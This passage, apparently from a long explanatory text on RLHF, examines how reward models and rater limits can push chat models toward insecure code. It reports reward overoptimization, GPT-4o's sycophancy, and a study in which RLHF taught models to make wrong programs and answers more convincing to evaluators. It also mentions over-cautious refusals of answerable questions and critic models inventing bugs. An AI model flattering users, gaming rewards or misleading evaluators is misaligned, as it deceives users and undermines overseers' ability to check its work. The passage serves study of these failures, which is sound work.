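- contained violent content,
- encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage it,
- denigrated a protected class,
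- gave harmful advice,
- expressed an opinion, or
- expressed a moral judgement.

The rating form had no field for whether code worked or whether it was secure. A rater could still mark down a broken program because it arguably failed to follow the instruction, or give it a low score for overall quality, but the rater had to think of testing it unprompted.

An earlier version of the form asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Code raises the same difficulty. A function that opens any path it receives is fine in a script that its author runs at home, but dangerous on a web server where strangers supply the path. The raters could not see where a customer's prompt came from or where the answer would go.

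OpenAI's published instructions, which are for the final evaluation, define harmless answers broadly enough to cover software, because such answers should not cause, among other things, damage to or loss of equipment or property. The examples, however, are about kindness, abusive language, violent or sexual content, bad real-world advice and illegal activity. OpenAI also told raters to be stricter in "high stakes" areas, and listed loan applications, therapy, and medical and legal advice. A careful rater could have inferred that a vulnerability in a payment system is also high stakes.

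OpenAI generally told raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This probably kept some guesses about unfamiliar programming languages out of the data but also reduced the number of code comparisons. The instruction works less well for security, because raters who have never heard of a type of attack don't know they lack the expertise to spot it. A rater with a year of Python experience would have no obvious reason to skip the /safedir function.

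The instructions given to raters seem to affect the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions. An instruction to look for vulnerabilities in code might also have affected the model, provided the raters could find them.

Later datasets have used better-qualified raters for code. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for the chip company Nvidia, including 8,857 about code. Three to five people judged each comparison, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Beyond the general guidelines, these raters had to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Both checks concern readability, so the raters received no special instruction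 to look for security flaws.

### A flaw that few raters notice

An invented case shows what this could do to a reward model. Suppose raters compare many pairs of working programs, of which one is secure and the other has a vulnerability. A rater who notices the vulnerability always prefers the secure program. A rater who doesn't notice it prefers the secure program only 35% of the time, because the extra checks make it harder to read. If a share d of the raters notice, the secure program wins this share of the comparisons:

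d × 1 + (1 − d) × 0.35

If 10% of raters notice the security difference, the secure program wins 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.415, or 41.5%, of comparisons. The fitted score difference, secure minus insecure, is ln(0.415 / 0.585) = −0.34. The reward model therefore scores the secure program lower, even though every rater who noticed the difference preferred it. Reinforcement learning then favours the insecure program because it scores higher.

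The secure program wins half of its comparisons with the vulnerable one when the detection rate, d, is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. At lower detection rates, training on these comparisons makes the reward model score the vulnerable program higher.

The result depends heavily on the 35%. If raters who miss the flaw preferred the secure program 45% of the time, the break-even detection rate would be 9%. If they preferred it 20% of the time, the rate would be 38%. If they preferred it more than half the time, the reward model would favour security even if nobody noticed a flaw. This is realistic, because ChatGPT's trainers liked answers that looked comprehensive, and a program with more checks can look more comprehensive. The example also assumes that raters who notice the flaw always choose the secure program. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, so some might have chosen a simpler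 program despite its vulnerability. If they chose the secure one only 90% of the time, and the 35% stayed the same, the break-even rate would rise to 27%.

The calculation also requires about 140 independent comparisons before a rate of 41.5% differs from an even split by two standard errors. InstructGPT's data contained so little code that the reward model probably had too few examples of most types of flaw to learn a preference in either direction. Its score would then have depended on more general features such as length, tone and tidiness.

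### How a single score merges different raters

Whether a rater noticed the flaw is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is information that affects a judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. With only two answers, this ranking is the same as a majority vote.

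*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that with three or more answers, a Borda count may fail to pick an answer that beats each of the others head to head. In an invented example with code, 60% of raters understand the attack and rank `realpath` first, the prefix check second and no check last. The other 40% strongly dislike the `realpath` version and rank it last, with the prefix check first and no check second.

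| Answer | Against `realpath` | Against prefix check | Against no check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `realpath` | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefix check | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No check | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The sound version beats both alternatives, but the prefix check gets the highest score because everybody agrees that it is better than no check. The 40% are rather unreasonable, and real raters might never behave this way. But the example shows that the break-even rate of 23% holds only for comparisons between two programs. When raters rank several programs at once, even a clear majority for the secure one may not give it the highest score.

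A ranking also leaves out how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In the earlier example with two programs, the 10% of raters who notice the flaw might rate the secure program 4 points higher on the scale from 1 to 7. If the others rated their favourite only 1 point higher, they would put the secure program 0.3 points behind on average. Across all raters, the secure program would then be ahead by an average of 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.13 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by ordinary least squares would recover this average. InstructGPT's raters did give marks from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss used only the order of the answers.

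Having more people judge each pair does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and discarded outliers. This guards against careless raters, but it can also discard the judgement of a lone rater who has found a vulnerability. If each of five raters independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 41% chance that at least one notices it, but less than a 1% chance that three or more do. In most cases where someone notices the flaw, the filter could therefore remove every judgement that takes it into account.

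Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that most raters like but a few reject would then have a wide range, and developers could penalize it for the risk. They tested the method on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. It detected the mixture, and penalizing risk made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving. They did not test it on code, where far fewer raters may object.

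### Reward models that judge code

OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its reward models on code, but researchers have measured it for publicly available ones. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, each with one program that is better by a known criterion. A reward model is right about a pair if it scores the better program higher, and guessing would be right half the time. Security accounted for 991 pairs, most of which show the same file before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability.

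| Reward model | Functional correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89% | 73% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 78% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 75% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 85% | 56% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 50% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 95% |

The first three are general-purpose models. AceMath was trained for mathematics and AceCodeRM for code, but AceCodeRM did no better than chance on security. Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for judging properties such as security and efficiency. That seems too harsh for the general-purpose models, which judged three out of four security pairs correctly, though they were clearly worse at security than at correctness. The correctness figures also overstate their ability somewhat, because most reward models did much worse on fixes from real projects than on solutions to programming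 contests.

Paul and colleagues trained a reward model, Themis-RM, that learned to recognize more secure code from comparisons. They used more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and usually told the model which criterion to apply to each pair. This instruction made relatively little difference. A version with 8 billion parameters averaged 89.8% over the five criteria with the instruction and 87.9% without it. Most of the improvement over existing models therefore seems to come from the comparisons.

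Part of the model's lead may come from similarities between its training and test data, since Paul and colleagues collected many of the pairs in both sets by the same procedure, although from different projects. In most of the security pairs, a programmer had already found and repaired the vulnerability, whereas the people ranking answers for OpenAI had to notice any vulnerability themselves.

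## Optimizing the chat model against the reward

Once the reward model exists, the third training step, reinforcement learning with PPO, needs no more human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 customer prompts with no demonstrations or rankings attached.

### One round of training

Each training episode begins with a randomly drawn prompt. The policy samples an answer one token at a time from its current probabilities, the reward model scores the complete answer, and the episode ends without a second turn. InstructGPT's training took 256,000 episodes, in 500 batches of 512, and each prompt came up about eight times.

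The policy learns only from answers it writes. If it writes a secure program 30% of the time, eight attempts at a prompt have a 94% chance of including at least one. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. A reward model that favours secure code has no effect on a prompt if the policy never writes a secure answer to it, although what it learns from similar prompts may carry over.

PPO compares the reward model's score for each answer with the expected reward, which a separate model called the value function estimates. The difference is the answer's advantage. Training makes the answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The value function makes a new estimate at every token, which helps assign credit to individual tokens, but the reward model's score covers the whole answer. If the /safedir function scores well because of its clear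 names and helpful comments, training can make `startswith` more likely too.

A single large update based on a few hundred answers could ruin the policy, so PPO limits how far each update has reason to go. For every token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. In the notation of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, PPO maximizes the average of

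min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT's ε was 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the policy wrote `realpath` when its probability was 0.1, and the advantage is 1. Raising the probability to 0.12 lifts this token's term from 1 to 1.2, but any further increase adds nothing. Now suppose the advantage is −1 and updates for other answers have raised the probability to 0.15. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. PPO uses the lower one, so clipping does not reduce the gain from lowering the probability again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the result a pessimistic bound.

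Clipping limits how fast the model changes, but not how much it changes in total. If a token's probability rose by 20% with every batch, it would go from 0.1 to about 0.5 in nine batches, and InstructGPT's training ran for 500 batches.

### The full objective

To limit the total change, Ouyang and colleagues added two terms to the reward. InstructGPT's training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π_RL(z) ]

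Here π_RL is the policy in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and E stands for an average. The first average is over prompts x and the policy's answers y, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. OpenAI did not give the values for ChatGPT in its launch post.

The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It lowers the reward for answers that the policy has become much more likely to write than the supervised model was. It is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable.

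With β at 0.02, the penalty is light. If training makes an answer 100 times as probable, the deduction is 0.02 × ln 100, or 0.09 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer an answer that scores 0.09 points higher only 52% of the time, so even a very slight preference can offset the penalty for a hundredfold increase in probability. The penalty still mattered, because human ratings of the finished models were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

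The γ term counteracts forgetting. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard language tasks that have little to do with customers' requests. The researchers therefore kept training the policy to predict pretraining text, using eight passages for every episode, which doubled the training time. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the lost performance on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with a β of 2, although in that experiment the penalty measured distance from GPT-3 itself. Because the γ term rewards predicting the pretraining text as it stands, it probably also preserves coding habits the base model learned from that text, including bad ones.

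### Where the optimization leads

Leaving γ aside, the policy that maximizes the remaining objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from the fact that, at the optimum, the score minus the penalty must be the same for every answer. If one answer were still worth more than another, moving a little probability towards it would improve the total. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study how training magnifies a flaw that raters like. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large value in their paper means strong optimization.)

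In the invented example of the secure and vulnerable programs, the secure program's fitted score was 0.34 lower when 10% of raters noticed the vulnerability. If the supervised model writes the secure program 30% of the time and the vulnerable one 70%, the odds of the secure program are 0.43 to 1. With β at 0.5, the optimum multiplies these odds by e^(−0.34/0.5) = 0.51. The new odds are 0.22 to 1, so the probability of the secure program falls to about 18%.

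We can check this with a score of 0 for the secure program and 0.34 for the vulnerable one. The secure program has become less likely, so its penalty is negative, and its score minus the penalty is 0 − 0.5 × ln(0.178/0.3) = 0.26. For the vulnerable program, the result is 0.34 − 0.5 × ln(0.822/0.7), also 0.26.

| Raters who notice | Score difference | Secure answers at β = 0.5 | Secure answers at β = 0.1 |
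|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.34 | 18% | 1.4% |
| 23% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | +0.73 | 65% | 99.8% |

Raters in the first row preferred the vulnerable program 58.5% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes it 98.6% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning tends to reproduce the proportions in its data, whereas reinforcement learning exaggerates them in either direction, and more so the weaker the penalty. When half the raters notice the flaw, reinforcement learning nearly eliminates the vulnerable program.

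At InstructGPT's own setting of 0.02, fewer than one answer in ten million would be secure at the optimum in the first row. Real models should not be expected to behave like that, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the formula only when it runs close to convergence with a sufficiently flexible model, whereas InstructGPT's training stopped after a fixed number of episodes.

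The effect also depends heavily on the model's initial probabilities. Shapira and colleagues prove that the shift between two kinds of answer is proportional to the product of their initial probabilities, so it is small if the model almost always gives one kind. If the supervised model wrote the secure program 99% of the time, the same score difference would lower that to 98% at β = 0.5 and 77% at β = 0.1. Good demonstrations therefore partly protect against a slightly wrong reward model, but less so as the optimization gets stronger.

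### What the step achieved for InstructGPT

The method worked very well by the measure it optimized. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The fairest test of reinforcement learning itself is a comparison with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

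InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a text, it did so in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check these answers against the source text, but they have no comparable text for checking whether a program mishandles a symbolic link.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had different effects on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised the largest model's share of truthful answers from 28% to 52%. The share that was both truthful and informative rose only from 25% to 27%, so most of the gain came from truthful answers that gave little information. After reinforcement learning with the γ term, 69% of answers were both truthful and informative.

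The losses appeared on public benchmarks. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different scales.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | RL, γ = 0 | RL, γ = 27.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
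| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The γ term recovered most of the performance lost to reinforcement learning on these tasks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Scores on DROP and translation remained below GPT-3's. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

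None of these figures measures the security of code. Ouyang and colleagues ran 14 automatic benchmarks, none of which involved writing a program, and the human ratings seldom concerned code. It would also be a mistake to assume that security stayed the same. The table shows that reinforcement learning damaged translation considerably while the ratings rose, and the researchers knew this only because they tested translation separately.

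### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Overoptimization begins when raising the score further makes the responses worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect the quality of its responses.

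Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

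The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b describe the quality of the proxy. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b × d. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. By d = 7.4 it has fallen back to 0, so the policy is no better than before training, even though its proxy score has risen throughout. With b = 0.4 instead, the gold score would peak at 1.79 when d is 4.5. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower b and about the same a.

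More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxy reward models were hardly better than chance. That threshold covers comparisons of all kinds, so it does not apply directly to code, where a reward model can reuse some of what it learned from other text. It still suggests caution about relying on a handful of comparisons for a rare type of vulnerability.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty did not raise the peak and only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. If every model trains for the same number of episodes, one without a penalty moves further along the curve and may pass the peak, which could explain the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues got with no penalty. Gao and colleagues add that their result could depend heavily on the training settings.

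Another way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The gold score peaks here too, as n increases. Best-of-n picks the highest score however small the margin, so with the two programs above, it returns the secure one only if all n answers are secure. If each answer has a 30% chance of being secure, the probability of this for four answers is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

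Overoptimization can also reverse an early improvement in security. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimization, the average scores of good and bad answers decide which kind becomes more common, but under strong optimization, a few very high scores can decide it instead. Suppose 30% of the supervised model's programs are secure and score 0.2, 65% are insecure and plain and score 0, and 5% are insecure but beautifully presented and score 1. The insecure programs average 0.07, so the reward model correctly scores secure programs higher on average.

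| | Secure | Plain, insecure | Polished, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| β = 1 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| β = 0.5 | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| β = 0.2 | 9% | 7% | 84% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

A developer who tested the policy after light training would see security improving slightly and might reasonably decide to continue.

The earlier case, in which most raters miss the vulnerability, is a different problem. In that case the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, and the share of secure programs falls from the first step. The experiments with the gold model could not have detected this problem, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since real raters can pick answers that only appear to match what they want.

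ChatGPT's developers repeated the cycle of ranking and reinforcement learning, which lets a new reward model correct mistakes the previous one made about unfamiliar answers. Using a simplified version of their formula, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. But if raters don't notice a vulnerability, another round of rankings will still favor the vulnerable program.

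### Long answers and flattering ones

ChatGPT's wordiness was an early public example, which OpenAI's launch post attributed to trainers' preference for longer answers and to "well-known over-optimization issues". The two causes work together, because if longer answers usually won the comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, even at lengths no rater would prefer. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

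Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance, but it did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

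In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also shows how much the training had changed since the 2022 outline. The answers for supervised fine-tuning now came from existing models as well as people. Reinforcement learning used reward signals from many sources to assess whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted these signals.

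The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 1 point higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so optimization favors it even though neither signal has changed.

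OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A user trial is a poor check on a reward based on what users like, because both favour flattery.

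The same weakness would affect code. Ratings carry some information about correctness, because users have a reason to press thumbs-down when a program crashes. But they have every reason to approve a program that runs, even if it contains a path traversal flaw that nobody has exploited yet. A model that agrees too readily is also a bad reviewer when asked to confirm that a prefix check is safe. But OpenAI's account is about personal conversations and gives no evidence on how the update affected code.

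### How far the problem persists

When OpenAI withdrew the update, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and regarded sycophancy as a problem for the whole industry. Later research gives them some support. Shapira and colleagues ran computational experiments with several models, datasets and ways of introducing bias. They found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and that the optimized models' behaviour shifted in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. A similar penalty for vulnerable code would require a reliable way to detect vulnerabilities during training.

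There is no settled theory of how much human feedback is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) still describes the work of Gao and colleagues as its closest experimental predecessor, and notes that they found no explicit law for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Developers therefore have no established formula for how many security judgements they would need to buy.

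Recent products have had the problem as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

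OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but the creatures also became more common when it was off, at nearly the same relative rate. Some of the model's answers then ended up in the supervised training data for later models, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the habit when they tested that model in Codex, by then the name of OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress it.

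The case is harmless, but the same mechanism could spread a coding habit. A reward that slightly favoured short file-handling functions for one group of users might spread prefix checks to everyone, and later models could learn them again from the earlier models' answers. This habit would be harder to trace than the goblins, which OpenAI could find by searching for a word. A search for `startswith` would mostly return sound code, because the function is dangerous only in certain places.

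## What human raters miss in code

As OpenAI (2022) acknowledged, ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Its reward came from a model of what trainers preferred. To see what such a reward measures, suppose that trainers simply approve or reject each program. Let c be the share of programs that are correct, s the share of correct programs that trainers approve, and f the share of wrong programs that they approve. Then

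approval = c × s + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 40% of the programs are correct, and trainers approve 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They then approve 50% of all programs. Training could raise this to 61% by making 62% of the programs correct. The model would get the same reward if training left every error in place but made wrong programs more convincing, so that trainers approved 48% of them.

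The model's incentive to write correct code depends on s − f. If trainers can't tell a secure program from a vulnerable one, they approve both equally often, and writing more secure programs doesn't increase the model's reward. Training that makes wrong programs more convincing also makes the next round of rankings less reliable. In the example, it lowers s − f from 0.50 to 0.32.

OpenAI found that making ChatGPT more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer correctly. To discourage only the wrong answers, the developers would have to know which ones were wrong.

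According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it became more accurate, which made it much harder for trainers to compare its answers.

### Fifty minutes per program

McAleese and colleagues provide the best evidence of how well ChatGPT's own trainers judged code. For their study of CriticGPT, a reviewing model, they hired contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English.

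To measure what reviewers miss, the researchers needed programs with known faults. Contractors therefore edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though they did not enforce this strictly. Their illustration is a function that should return n separate empty lists:

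```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The original version created each list separately, but the edited version puts the same list in n places. Both return `[[], [], []]` when n is 3, so a quick test passes. But if the caller appends 1 to the first list, the edited version's result becomes `[[1], [1], [1]]`.

Other contractors, CriticGPT, and an ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt then reviewed the edited programs. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers chart the three catch rates but don't print the percentages. When contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

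The researchers also used natural errors, taken from programs that a ChatGPT trainer had marked down for a clear fault. For these errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The natural errors were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find.

They were also errors that somebody had already found. The inserted bugs are similarly limited, because contractors can only insert bugs they can think of. Neither set can show how often reviewers miss a type of flaw that none of them has heard of.

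McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and found that contractors had done worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked specialized knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

### Errors in "flawless" training data

The researchers next ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first trainer had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The reviews found hundreds of errors. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had been trained to review code.

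A second contractor without a critique gave a similarly poor rating to "flawless" answers only 6% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged 500 out of 1,000 answers, contractors would downgrade 120 with its help and about 60 without it, so the number would double, not quadruple. McAleese and colleagues do not report the share it flagged. Some of the downgrades may also be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about a problem CriticGPT has invented.

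Even the lower figure is cause for concern about the training data, because it means a second trainer saw serious flaws in about one in 17 answers that looked perfect to the first.

### Invented bugs and nitpicks

OpenAI trained CriticGPT in much the same way as ChatGPT, except that most of the programs contained an inserted bug that the rater knew about. This gave raters some of the ground truth they otherwise lacked. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but they agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug. Critic models trained without the inserted bugs performed far worse in automatic evaluations.

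A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one or a nitpick. CriticGPT produced fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. In its review of the /safedir function, it correctly warned about the prefix check, but then also claimed that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities, when read-only access is normally safer.

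Another printed example shows how hard such comments can be to judge, because a correct one and a doubtful one can sound equally expert to someone who doesn't know the library the code uses. A participant in the study by Perry and colleagues wrote code that encrypts a message but discards the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. CriticGPT rightly objected. It also objected to the line that imports the encryption library, pycryptodome, under the name Crypto, claiming that the library prefers Cryptodome. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented, but don't say which. The claim about the name is the more likely candidate, since the standard pycryptodome package installs itself as Crypto.

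The researchers controlled the balance between missed and invented bugs with a search. For each program, CriticGPT generated 28 critiques, and the system picked the one with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of passages criticized

Suppose a critique of two passages has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique of five passages has a score of 0.6. If m, the amount added for each passage, is 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1.1. If m is 0.2, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.6 against 1.4. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting was too expensive.

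Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone. Other contractors preferred these joint reviews to unassisted human ones 60.4% of the time, close to the rate for CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output, which can remove invented bugs but can't catch real ones that CriticGPT missed.

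CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors inserted. If they seldom inserted a certain kind of vulnerability, training did little to reward the critic for reporting it.

An early version of the critic also failed to help people in a harder test. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The contractors did worse as the problems got harder, and the critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task, since it wrote one critique of each solution, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a passing solution.

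McAleese and colleagues did not train a new ChatGPT on rankings made with the critic's help. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs produce a better model, but noted that this might be wrong because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own, which reinforcement learning could then exploit.

### Wrong programs that became harder to reject

CriticGPT's reviewers judged a fixed set of programs, but reinforcement learning changes the programs people have to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators on a model's answers from before and after this training.

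The programming task used a model with about 7 billion parameters and problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

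For the reading task, another model of similar size chose between two answers to each question from QuALITY, a set of passages of about 5,000 tokens each, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

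The researchers trained the reading model separately with each of two rewards. One was modelled on earlier judgements of such arguments by people who had no time limit. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how their evaluators tested code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem.

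Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but the evaluators' judgements did.

| | Programming | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +14.3 | +6.0 | +9.4 |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

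Programmers who could run the code already misjudged almost one program in three before the reinforcement learning, and nearly half after it. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of problems does not explain the increase.

Nine of the ten programming evaluators became less accurate, but not for lack of effort. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests.

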